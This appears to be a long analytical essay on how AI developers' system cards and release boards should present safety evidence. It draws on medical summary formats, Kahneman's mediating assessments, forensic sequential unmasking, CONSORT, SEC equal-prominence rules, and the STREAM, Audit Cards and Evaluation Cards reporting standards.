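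Important judgements in an FDA review can be missing from the drug's label. The leader of the FDA team that reviewed the sleeping pill Rozerem wrote that its effect was of "marginal clinical significance" and that the intended patients did not seem to recognise any benefit. The label omitted these doubts. The label for the cancer drug Zometa warned that an unapproved higher dose could damage the kidneys, but did not mention that deaths in the trials had risen from 19% to 33% at that dose. Anyone could have looked up the reviews, so publishing the evidence was not enough.

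Schwartz and Woloshin developed the drug facts box as a remedy. It is a single page with a table that compares what happened to people who took the drug and people who didn't, covering both benefits and side effects. They founded and own shares in a company, Informulary, which gives them a financial interest in the idea.

Schwartz and colleagues tested the box in two trials in 2009, showing participants prescription drug advertisements with either a facts box or the usual page of small print. HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers* gives the results. In the first trial, with 231 adults, 70% of those who saw the box recognised that one heartburn drug was much more effective than the other, compared with 8% of those who saw the small print. In the second, with 219 adults, 72% of those who saw the box identified how little a statin reduced the risk of death, compared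 with 9% of those who didn't. In that trial, most people without the box overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

The heartburn trial also measured whether people chose the better option, which the impact assessment card experiment did not. Real Health reports that 68% of people who saw the box chose the more effective drug, compared with 31% of those who did not. This is some of the best evidence that a good summary can improve a decision. But the usual small print often contains no figures on how well a drug works, so people who saw the box had better information as well as a better layout.

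Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, removed that advantage by giving 2,305 British adults the same facts in either a table or prose. The facts were about either a flu vaccine or antibiotics for ear infections. People who saw the table answered 79.6% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 69.7% for the prose. The benefit appeared at every level of education. Six weeks later, without the information in front of them, the table group scored 29.8% and the prose group 27.7%.

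The table did not change what people decided. About 63% of those who saw it would have recommended the treatment to a relative, compared with 61% of those who read the prose. Brick and colleagues chose treatments without a clear best option, so a table might still improve decisions when one option is worse. But the result suggests that better comprehension won't automatically change a decision, especially when people already have opinions about the subject.

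Some participants also misread the table. About 8% of those who left comments raised the sample size, and many of them thought "out of 100" meant that only 100 people had taken part in the research, when the figures came from much larger studies. Readers of a system card that reports success in "3 out of 10 attempts" could make the opposite mistake and assume a larger sample, when 10 might be the actual number of attempts.

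Experts disagree about how far to act on this evidence. The FDA's advisory committee on risk communication unanimously urged the agency in March 2009 to require drug fact boxes (*FDA considers drug fact boxes*, The Dartmouth, 2009). Four years later, the FDA still wanted at least three to five more years to decide. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, says the boxes improve decisions. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* is more cautious, noting that the writers of one guideline on health information made no clear recommendation and found only two small trials that met their criteria.

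### Summaries for expert panels

A release decision is more like a medical guideline panel's decision than a shopper's choice of heartburn drug. Panel members have some expertise and read long reviews of the evidence before recommending a treatment for everyone. In *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, Sharp, Awang Baki and colleagues (2022) found five randomised trials of summary formats with people who might sit on such panels. Three of the trials showed improved understanding.

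"Summary of findings" tables list the main outcomes of a medical review, with the size of each effect and the quality of the evidence. In a trial with 33 staff of Cochrane, which publishes such reviews, 93% of those given a review with the table could state the risk for untreated patients, compared with 44% of those given the review alone. For treated patients, the figures were 87% and 11%. Finding the risk for untreated patients took 1.5 minutes with the table and 4 minutes without it.

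The table less clearly helped with questions of judgement. More people with the table could identify how confident the reviewers were in their evidence (87% against 67%) and which outcomes were important (53% against 33%), but with so few participants these differences could easily be chance. People with the table were no faster at either task. An executive deciding on a release needs to know how far to trust the evidence at least as much as any single score.

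In the trial closest to a real decision, participants found evidence clearer and more accessible when a short summary came before the full review, but they did not understand it significantly better. The participants were 70 doctors, officials and other specialists in Kenya, who received evidence on newborn care and hand hygiene a month before a workshop where they would write national guidelines. Some of it came as ordinary reviews, some with summary tables added, and some in this summary-first, "graded-entry" format. In another trial, patients' representatives and doctors rated an infographic as much more pleasant to read than a plain-language summary but learned about the same from both. Developers therefore shouldn't treat praise for a new summary page as evidence that it improves understanding.

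Drug facts boxes and summary-of-findings tables give readers numbers and leave the choice to them. The first page of a system card instead gives a verdict, such as "the risk is low", in which the developer has already made part of the judgement. The medical trials are therefore good evidence for putting a short, well-organised account of the main results near the front, but much weaker evidence for opening with the developer's conclusion.

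### Does a first-page verdict stop people from checking?

The main objection to putting the conclusion first is that someone who reads on page one that the risk is low has less reason to look at the safeguards on page 53. It also makes a mistake in the summary more harmful. Only people who went on to read the detailed section of the Fable 5 card could have noticed that Anthropic's summary gave the wrong alignment rating.

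Supporters can reply that people who stop after one page will do so wherever the verdict appears. If it comes at the end, these readers will miss it and probably form their own from less relevant material. The first page should therefore give both the verdict and the reasons for it, much as ISA 700 requires the basis for an auditor's opinion to come directly after the opinion.

METR's review of Anthropic's August report puts the verdict and its main qualification in a single sentence. The August report itself discusses the limitations of its misalignment argument long after the executive summary. Putting the verdict first does little to encourage readers to check it when the material they need is that far away.

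To be useful, the stated basis for a conclusion about an AI model would have to contain more than the basis in an auditor's report usually does. For example, after stating that a model cannot replace the rare experts needed to make new biological weapons, the developer could name the two or three tests that mattered most and say whether the safeguards were on. It could also give the score that would have changed its conclusion and the strongest reason to think the tests missed something. This would take perhaps half a page for each major risk, and a reader who doubted the conclusion would know where to look next.

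The comparison with auditing is weaker on the question of who writes the verdict. An auditor's opinion comes from outside the company and takes one of a few standard forms, so investors know what a clean opinion means and notice when they don't get one. A developer that opens its report by rating risk as "low" is assessing its own product with a word that has no fixed meaning. It also chooses which reasons to put beside the verdict, and a slanted selection could make the verdict look just as well supported as a fair one would.

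When a report puts its conclusion first, readers see the company's answer before the evidence, even if the evidence is presented fairly. A board member who already knows that the company rates the risk as low may read the same half page of evidence more generously than one who has to reach a rating alone. An experiment on whether to show people an AI's summary before or after the evidence is directly relevant to this concern.

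## The case for reading the evidence before the conclusion

People who want the evidence first want decision-makers to judge each risk before they see anyone's overall rating. They worry that readers who already know the verdict can fit almost any result to it. If the rating is "low", an attack that the safeguards stopped seems to confirm it, and a board member may assume that the company has already taken into account any attack that got through.

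The argument for reading the evidence first is strongest where the evidence is ambiguous. A reader could reasonably find Mythos 5.1's inconclusive score in the simulated influence campaign either mildly reassuring or worrying. Someone who has just read that the risks are low will probably find it reassuring.

An early verdict also makes a board's agreement harder to interpret. If five directors read "low" on page one and then all rate the risk "low", the evidence may support that rating, or they may be repeating what they read. If each had written down a rating before reading the verdict, their agreement would mean much more, and any disagreement would show the board where to look. Directors also lose little by waiting an hour to read the verdict, whereas they can't forget it once they have read it.

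### AI summaries before and after the reviews

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how much a summary's position matters, using AI summaries of Amazon product reviews. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis. The 278 participants, all US adults, imagined that a friend had asked them to buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags.

For each product, participants first saw the title, picture and description. They then read either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews themselves, and finally read the other. After each stage, they used five-point scales to rate how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

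Wang and colleagues made a positive and a negative version of each summary by reversing its judgements, so a camera described as easy to use in one version was described as difficult to use in the other. They also varied whether the reviews were positive or negative, so the summary and the reviews sometimes conflicted. They measured each source's influence by how far a participant's rating moved in that source's direction immediately after the participant read the source.

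When the AI summary came before the reviews, the average influence of the two sources was 0.250 points higher for attitude and 0.221 higher for purchase intent. Almost all of this increase came from the summary. In a separate analysis of the summary alone, reading it first increased its influence by 0.503 points for attitude and 0.442 for purchase intent. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, though this analysis was not part of the original plan.

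This supports the worry about early verdicts, because people gave the summary more weight when they had not yet read the reviews behind it. However, the effect was much larger for negative summaries. The coefficients imply that reading the summary first added about 0.87 points to its influence on attitude when it was negative, and about 0.14 when it was positive. The smaller figure may be more relevant here, because a verdict that the risk is low is good news. Participants may also have already liked the products from the sellers' descriptions, which would have left their ratings less room to rise than to fall.

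The reviews could also correct a first impression, since participants sided more with the reviews when the two sources conflicted. This somewhat reduces the concern about putting the conclusion first, provided that readers reach the evidence.

Participants tended to underestimate the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in 27% to 28% of cases. This analysis was also exploratory, but it suggests that asking directors whether the executive summary swayed them would be a poor way to find out.

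Shoppers are a weak stand-in for a safety board. The participants received $2.50 for about ten minutes' work and bought nothing. They judged alone, whereas board members can question staff and argue with each other. There was also no correct rating, so the experiment shows that the summary's position changed people's opinions but not that it made those opinions less accurate. A board might be less easily swayed because its members have more experience and more at stake. But it might rely on the summary more, because a system card is much harder to check than four short reviews.

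In January, Banal-Estañol et al. (2026) registered *Do AI-Generated Assessments Affect Social Impact Scoring by Human Evaluators?*, a trial somewhat closer to a board's work. Assessors with varying expertise score a proposal's social impact, then read an AI-generated assessment and may revise their score.

### The mediating assessments protocol

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony designed a procedure for delaying the overall judgement in large business decisions, and published it in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2019 as *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. The procedure uses "mediating assessments", ratings of separate parts of a decision made before anyone judges the whole. Kahneman said that an essential purpose was "to delay intuition", the NZ Herald reported.

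One of their examples is a board that is considering whether to buy a competitor:

1. The team investigating the deal identifies a handful of key questions in advance, such as the likely cost savings, hidden liabilities and whether the two companies' cultures are compatible.
2. The team writes a chapter on each question and ends it with a rating of how strongly that chapter's evidence argues for or against the deal. It ignores the other chapters and how important the question is.
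3. The directors take the chapters one at a time. They consider, first individually and then as a group, whether to accept or change the team's rating.
4. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole until the board has finished all the ratings and can see them together. The directors then discuss the deal and vote.

The board should start with any question that could settle the matter alone, and it can stop early if it discovers a deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud. Kahneman and his co-authors included no formula for combining the ratings because they wanted to leave room for experienced people's intuition once they had seen all the parts.

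The protocol is based on the idea that people form impressions quickly from little evidence, change them slowly, and make them more consistent than the facts. Numerical ratings also help reduce the ambiguity of vague words. At one venture capital firm that adopted the protocol, when someone called a company's managers "strong", colleagues could take it as praise or as a hint of doubt, depending on what they already thought of the company. The word "low" is ambiguous in the same way in a risk report.

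Most of the evidence for the protocol comes from job interviews. In 1956 Kahneman had interviewers in the Israeli Army score recruits on six separate traits instead of giving one overall impression. The average of the six scores predicted recruits' later performance better than the overall impressions had. An intuitive judgement made after the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

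Later research also favours structured interviews, in which interviewers rate a fixed list of traits before reaching a conclusion. Sackett et al. (2021) reanalysed earlier meta-analyses and ranked structured interviews above every other selection method they considered. They estimated a correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones (figures reproduced in Master HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*).

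But structured interviews also have other features, such as standard questions and predefined scales, so these figures can't show how much of the benefit comes from delaying the overall judgement. Structure also doesn't remove the effect of first impressions. *Any slice is predictive* cites research in which they still mattered when trained assessors rated people in simulated work exercises.

There is much less evidence on the protocol itself. Members of the venture capital firm said that it saved time and had led to distinctly better decisions on several investments, but Kahneman and colleagues acknowledged that "quantitative effects will take years to assess". The effects would be even harder to assess for AI releases, because an employer eventually learns how well its recruits perform, while a board may never learn whether a model it held back would have caused harm.

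Some research also casts doubt on the protocol's last step, combining the ratings by judgement. Neumann et al. (2021) cite work showing that combining information by a fixed rule can make predictions of people's performance 50% more accurate. A release board has no record of past disasters to calculate the right weights from, but it could still use a simple rule, such as blocking the release if the score on any one risk is bad enough. Capability thresholds are meant to work in roughly this way.

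*The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a passage from the book *Noise*, describes a later version of the protocol in which people should rate a case by comparing it with others where possible. A release board would have to choose its comparisons carefully, because if it always compared a new model with the last one, it could miss the gradual drift seen in Anthropic's cards.

The protocol still lets directors see the deal team's rating for each chapter before they settle on their own, which could anchor them. In a risk report, those ratings are the developer's verdicts on risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. A board that wanted independent scores would have to hide these verdicts as well, and forensic scientists have a procedure for doing something similar.

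### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic examiners often compare a trace from a crime scene, such as a smudged fingerprint, with a sample from a suspect. If they study the suspect's print first, they may look for its features in the smudge. The letter *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), by Itiel Dror and colleagues, proposed linear sequential unmasking to prevent this.

The examiner records the trace's distinctive features before seeing the suspect's print, then compares the two. The examiner can still revise the original analysis, but the method limits which changes are allowed, and *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* adds that examiners should document them. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, applies the same principle to juries, who should hear an audio recording before they read its transcript.

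Dror and Jeff Kukucka later expanded the method to cover other expert decisions. Experts using this version start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A pathologist, for example, would examine a body before reading the person's medical history. Some laboratories might also need someone to control what examiners see. CSAFE's *How Much Information is Too Much?* (2019) describes a "case manager" who knows the full context and gives each examiner only what the task requires.

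There is good evidence that context can bias forensic examiners. In an early experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. Dror argues that experience doesn't protect people from bias and can make it worse, because experts have stronger expectations.

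There is much less evidence that changing the order solves the problem. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) describes a preregistered test with 308 people, most of whom had never assessed a criminal's risk of reoffending. Participants read about a fictional man convicted of rape and scored him on a standard risk scale, which put his risk below average. They then said whether their own assessment would match the scale's result.

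One group saw only the facts needed for the scale, and 48% of them departed from its result. A second group also saw irrelevant details before using the scale, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim, and 76% departed from it. The remaining participants saw those details only after using the scale and learning the correct result, but 72% departed from it. Almost everyone who disagreed with the scale thought the man was more dangerous than its result indicated.

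*Blind to the Truth?* reports a similar result from another preregistered experiment, in which 467 people assessed the credibility of a victim's statement. Background information did not affect their scores on four specific criteria but strongly biased their final judgement. Giving them the information after the scoring, rather than before, did not reduce the bias.

Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride objected that the risk assessment experiment was not a fair test, because the expanded method would exclude irrelevant details instead of showing them later. They also pointed out that real experts aren't told the correct score. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) replied that forensic psychologists have little guidance on what counts as relevant and probably often use irrelevant details. They agreed that researchers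 still need to test the method with experts and include its other parts, such as documenting each change of mind. When CSAFE publicised a worksheet for the expanded method, its developers were still looking for laboratories to help test it.

These experiments suggest that recording scores first may protect a release board's scores but not its decision. The comparison is imperfect because a developer's verdict is relevant, unlike an offender's lack of empathy. The developer's staff know the tests well, so a director who shifts towards their view may be right to do so. But the board should at least be able to see that the director's view changed and why.

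### How a release board could use the method

Suppose a board of five has to decide whether to release a model. The developer's report covers four risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and misalignment. The board could combine the two procedures as follows:

1. Before the results arrive, the board agrees on one question for every risk: how likely is it that releasing the model as planned would break the company's safety commitments? Members will answer with a percentage.
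2. A coordinator who did not write the report prepares a short packet on each risk. It includes the results, the test conditions, experts' scores for comparison and known weaknesses of the tests. It leaves out the executive summary, all ratings and any heading that states a conclusion, as many do in Anthropic's August Risk Report.
3. Members read the packets alone and in different orders, in case order affects their judgement as the belief-adjustment model, a theory of how people revise opinions, predicts. After each packet they write down a percentage and their main reason.
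4. The coordinator collects these estimates and then hands out the developer's verdicts and reasoning. Members may revise their estimates in writing, but the originals stay on record.
5. The board looks at both sets of estimates and discusses the risks one at a time. Only then does it discuss the release as a whole.

The numbers below are invented to show what the board might learn. The developer has rated all four risks as low.

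| Risk | Private estimates | After reading the verdict | What to discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 5, 5, 10, 10, 15% | 5, 5, 5, 10, 10% | Very little |
| Cyberattacks | 5, 10, 30, 50, 60% | 5, 10, 10, 15, 20% | Why three members changed their minds |
| Automated AI research | 30, 35, 40, 40, 50% | 30, 35, 35, 40, 45% | Why the whole board disagrees with the developer |
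| Misalignment | 10, 10, 15, 20, 70% | 10, 10, 15, 15, 70% | What worries one member so much |

The cyberattack estimates best show what an early verdict could hide. If everyone had read the verdict first, the board might have seen only estimates between 5% and 20% and concluded that its members broadly agreed. With both sets of estimates, the chair can ask the three members what changed their minds. They would have a good reason if, for example, the developer had explained that a successful attack exploited a flaw it has since fixed. If they can't name anything they learned, the board should give more weight to their original estimates.

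Because people in the sequencing experiments often overrode a sound score, the board should also decide in advance what happens when it wants to override one. It could require a written explanation before releasing a model if the median private estimate for any risk was above, say, 25%. In this example, the rule would apply to cyberattacks and automated AI research.

At OpenAI, company leadership briefs the board's safety committee on evaluations. The main change would be to hold that briefing after the committee members had recorded their estimates.

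### Time, context and the public verdict

This procedure asks busy directors to read evidence that an executive summary would let them skip, but the packets could be short. At 250 words a minute, four packets of five pages each, with 500 words a page, would take about 40 minutes, or about a third of the time an average system card takes. Kahneman and colleagues expected their own protocol to add little work, because a good team investigates the key questions anyway. When a decision is too urgent even for this, such as whether to withdraw a model during a cyberattack, the conclusion should come first.

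Short packets create a different problem because someone has to choose what goes into them. A coordinator who picked only the mildest results would steer members toward a favorable conclusion, even without stating one. An outside evaluator, or the colleagues who look for weaknesses in the developer's draft, would be better suited to choose the contents than anyone who reports to the product team. Members should also be able to ask for the full chapter.

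A more basic objection is that context makes experts more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes this as a persistent argument in forensic science and summarises a reply by William Thompson. Thompson found through modelling that irrelevant information can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person if it leads an examiner to declare a match on weaker evidence. Similarly, an approaching launch date could lead members of a release board to demand stronger evidence before they call a model unsafe.

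Experts may not agree on which context is harmful, though. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review a child's police interview and a suspect's statement. Nineteen would read the interview transcript first, then watch the recording and end with the suspect's statement, while 16 would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some considered the recording the most accurate evidence, and others feared that the child's emotions would bias them.

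AI evaluators would face similar disputes. Anthropic's explanation that a test had probably reached its ceiling is partly a fact about the test and partly an argument for discounting the result. The packet should probably include it, since a director who didn't know about the ceiling could misread the score. The board needs to postpone only ratings and recommendations, which its members will still see before they decide. Otgaar and colleagues advise reporting the order in which experts read the evidence and each change in their view. If a dispute about what to include can't be settled, following that advice would at least let others check the effect of the disputed material.

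The board can finish scoring the four packets privately before the company publishes anything. The public report can then open with the conclusion, as an auditor's report does, because customers and journalists need a verdict and few of them will score the packets before reading it. The company could also publish the range of the board's estimates beside its own verdict, without names so that directors feel free to be frank.

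The procedure will work less well for executives, because a chief executive who has followed the tests for weeks already knows what the staff think and when the company hopes to launch. Independent directors and outside reviewers are less likely to know these things before they read the evidence, so their private estimates should carry more weight as a check on the developer's verdict.

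## The case for fixing content, wording and prominence by rule

Whether a report opens with its conclusion or its evidence, somebody has to choose which evidence to include. That person usually works for the developer, which makes money once it releases the model. Even an honest writer may then find a reassuring test more convincing than a worrying one. People who favour fixed rules therefore want the rules, rather than the writer, to determine content, wording and prominence.

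In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give examples of what can happen when companies control the safety evidence on their own products. Merck, for instance, obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before it left the market. The case for a rule doesn't depend on AI developers behaving like this, because a rule could also help candid developers. A developer that volunteers a bad result can look worse than a competitor that omits the same result, and requiring everyone to report it would reduce that disadvantage.

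Fixed wording would also make reports easier to compare. If a rule defined verbs such as Anthropic's "treat" and "judge", readers would know whether the evidence had changed or only the phrasing.

### Checklists for medical trials

Medical researchers have had a rule about content since 1996, when they published CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist for reports of randomised trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items. Several make it harder to present a trial selectively by requiring researchers to disclose outcomes they added after the trial began, all harms in each group, and the funder's role.

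One item that comes close to a rule about wording requires researchers to give both the absolute and the relative effect for outcomes that either happen or don't, such as a stroke. If a drug lowers the risk from two in a thousand to one in a thousand, they can't report only that it halves the risk.

CONSORT for Abstracts is a separate checklist for the summary at the top of a paper. Its developers wrote it because readers often judge a trial by the abstract alone, according to *Assessment of adherence to the CONSORT statement for quality of reports* (Ghimire, Kyung and colleagues, 2012). The checklist is therefore a close precedent for a rule on the executive summaries of system cards.

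There is fairly good evidence that these checklists improve reporting, but the improvement depends on enforcement. A Cochrane review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, found that papers in journals that endorsed CONSORT reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than papers in other journals. Hopewell and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the checklist was the cause. Journals that endorse it may also have more careful editors.

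*Effect of editors’ implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts* (Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues, 2012) sampled up to 60 trial reports a year from each of five leading journals from 2006 to 2009, starting before the abstract checklist came out. Two of the journals did not mention the checklist in their instructions to authors, one mentioned it but had no policy for implementing it, and editors at the other two actively implemented it. EASE's digest for science editors, *Editors’ implementation of CONSORT guidelines* (2013), reports that abstracts improved where editors had a policy for implementing the checklist, and that merely circulating it was generally ineffective.

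Later studies found modest and uneven progress. In *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry*, the average abstract scored 6.9 out of 18 before the checklist and 8.2 after it. After the checklist, abstracts in journals that endorsed CONSORT scored almost the same as those in journals that didn't. *Abstracts reporting of HIV/AIDS randomized controlled trials* reports improvement on some items, such as funding and randomisation, but not on others. Both studies compare abstracts from before and after the checklist, so other changes in medical publishing could explain some of the improvement.

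*Evaluating the completeness of the reporting of abstracts* reports that none of its ten nursing journals had endorsed the abstract checklist, and recommends that journals require it for submission. This would be hard to copy in AI because developers publish system cards on their own websites, and no editor can send them back. I expect an AI checklist without someone in that role to work about as well as one that a journal mentions but doesn't enforce.

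CONSORT also leaves most of the layout to the writer. Hopewell and colleagues do not suggest a "rigid structure" and ask only that researchers address each item somewhere in the article. Researchers could therefore meet the checklist's requirement to list every harm by using a table that few readers reach.

### The equal-prominence rule

US securities regulation covers prominence. American companies calculate their official results under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), but many also announce their own adjusted figures, such as profit before the cost of closing factories. Adjusted figures can be informative, and often look better than the official ones.

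Since 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies that use an adjusted figure in a filing or an earnings release to present the closest official figure with "equal or greater prominence" (Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K). SEC staff guidance, revised in December 2022, gives examples of breaches, such as putting the adjusted figure before the official one, leaving the official figure out of a headline that contains the adjusted one, printing the adjusted figure in larger or bolder type, or calling the adjusted result a "record" without describing the official result just as prominently.

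Suppose a company has an official loss of $20 million and an adjusted profit of $50 million. It can publish both, but a headline that mentions the profit has to give the loss first. In December 2018 the SEC fined the security company ADT $100,000 for giving adjusted figures more prominence than official ones in its earnings releases.

There is some evidence that emphasis affects investors. In a 2005 study of quarterly press releases, Robert Bowen, Angela Davis and Dawn Matsumoto found that companies tended to emphasise whichever figure made them look better, and that share prices responded more strongly to the figures that companies emphasised more. But companies may have emphasised the more informative figures, so this study can't isolate the effect of layout. W. Brooke Elliott tested this more directly in a 2006 experiment, and found that emphasis on the adjusted figure influenced non-professional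 investors. A side-by-side reconciliation of the two figures reduced the effect.

An equal-prominence rule could have changed Anthropic's launch page for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic opened the page's safety paragraph with the model's record score on its behavioural audit and reported the low refusal rate only in the system card. Under a rule like the SEC's, Anthropic would have had to give the refusal rate equal prominence if it announced the record.

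But this would require a regulator to decide in advance that the refusal rate is the figure that matters. The SEC's rule works because accountants have already agreed how to calculate official profit. AI evaluators have no equivalent agreed measure, and a developer could reasonably argue that its behavioural audit tells people more than a refusal test does.

### STREAM

The most detailed proposal for AI reports is STREAM, short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with feedback from 23 outside experts, some of them at AI companies. The first version covers one kind of test, sets of questions or tasks on chemical and biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories:

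| Category | Example of what the developer must state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The scores that would show a dangerous ability to be present or absent |
| Test construction and grading | The number of questions and the scoring method |
| Elicitation | The version of the model and the safeguards active during the test |
| Model performance | The average or best score, with its uncertainty |
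| Comparison | Human experts' scores, or the reason for leaving them out |
| Interpretation | The evidence that would have changed the conclusion |

A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it and nothing otherwise. For example, one criterion is that the developer disclose how long its staff had to consider the results before release. A vague statement earns half a point, and a rough number of days earns a full point. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion.

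Several criteria address weaknesses in current system cards. Developers have to report notable disagreements about how to interpret the results, which a one-word rating like "low" conceals. They also have to justify comparing a model with other models instead of with human experts. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models only with each other can hide the kind of gradual drift seen in Anthropic's cards.

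Some details would help people build weapons, so STREAM lets developers withhold them from the public. Developers who do so must share the details with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

STREAM sets few rules for layout. Developers must put the information in the report itself and get no credit for linking to another paper, but the accompanying template is optional and they can rearrange it. They could meet all the criteria and still put the most worrying result on the last page.

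The standard could also make long reports longer. At most 23 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. Five of the 23 concern the overall interpretation and need only one answer per report, so a developer that ran ten tests might have to supply up to 185 answers. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of these take only a few sentences, but together they still add up to a lot of text, which makes a rule about prominence more useful.

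### How three reports compared with STREAM

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately before the group settled disagreements. They also invited each company to comment. The table shows the test that each developer documented best:

| Model | Best-documented test | Criteria at least partly met |
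|---|---|---|
| o3 | Questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Practical biology questions | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions, and a set on weapons-related knowledge | 5 of 19 |

Other tests in the same reports often did worse. OpenAI met 8 of 22 criteria for a set of long-form questions on biological risk.

If a developer had copied the best practice for each criterion from the three reports, its own report would have at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight. This is a good argument for a common rule, because much of the missing information can't have been too secret or too costly to publish if a competitor had published the same kind of information.

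No report met the other seven criteria. For instance, none gave an example question or concrete conditions that would have changed its conclusion. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan the steps of an attack, which would raise very different concerns.

All three analysts who scored the reports had helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could score some criteria differently. The developers published their reports before the standard existed, so they could not have been trying to meet it. Reed and colleagues also thought that reporting was becoming more detailed, and the much longer system cards of 2026 might well score higher.

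### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

STREAM concentrates on the test, but Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, also want reports to describe the evaluators. Their checklist covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They also want evaluators to justify their choices and disclose their assumptions and limitations.

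Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 if it was absent, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and lowest for access and resources (0.35) and how the developer had selected and paid the evaluators (0.15). Readers need the information in these last two categories to judge whether someone had a reason to produce a favourable result.

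Scores also varied within a single company. Four Google DeepMind documents from 2024 scored 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, in order of publication. This suggests that a report's score depends a lot on who writes it, and a rule would help to reduce that variation.

The Evaluation Cards platform goes further than either checklist because developers don't control how it displays their results. Reuel and colleagues collect published scores and show them in a common format. Readers first see a plain-language view, where every test summary has fields for what the test measures, its main caveat and its intended use, so a developer can't move the caveat to an appendix.

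The platform also flags missing information. If a developer hasn't disclosed its prompts, the summary includes the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases in which both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported a score for the same model and test. In those cases, the developers had disclosed none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outside evaluators had disclosed only 16.6% of them.

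Participants in the project's interviews liked the cards, and one called the time saved "huge". But Reuel and colleagues had not yet run a systematic usability study, and the trials of medical summaries show that people can prefer a format without understanding the evidence any better.

### Results with and without safeguards

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) propose the narrower rule that developers should report dangerous-capability results from both before and after they add safeguards.

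Two short tests on older models illustrate why readers need both. Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Dangerous requests answered |
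|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

A reader who saw only the chemistry scores would think GPT-4o and o1 equally risky, although GPT-4o was far more willing to help. If the report gave only each model's willingness to help, a reader might treat o1 like Gemini 1.5 Pro and miss that o1 would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed. Bowen and colleagues present this comparison as an illustration, not a formal safety evaluation.

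They found that OpenAI reported results both with and without safeguards for o1, while Anthropic reported only results without safeguards for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic's recent cards include both, though not always for the same ability.

This may be the best place to try an equal-prominence rule in AI. A regulator could require any summary that gives a result with safeguards to give the result without them in the same sentence or table row, whichever tests the developer had chosen. The rule would still need to put the higher score first, because removing safeguards doesn't always reveal a model's full ability. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 did better on two tests with its safeguards in place, possibly because the training that removed its refusals also damaged its performance.

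### What the law requires

Current AI laws require certain content but leave the layout to developers. Staufer and colleagues found that the rules have the same gaps as the reports. Of the 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies they examined, only two called for disclosure of evaluators' access and resources, and one of those was a draft of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

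The EU published the final Code in July 2025. It is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models in August 2026. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a model report that explains why they consider the risks acceptable and when that reasoning would no longer hold. The report must also describe their evaluations, their safeguards and how they decided to go ahead.

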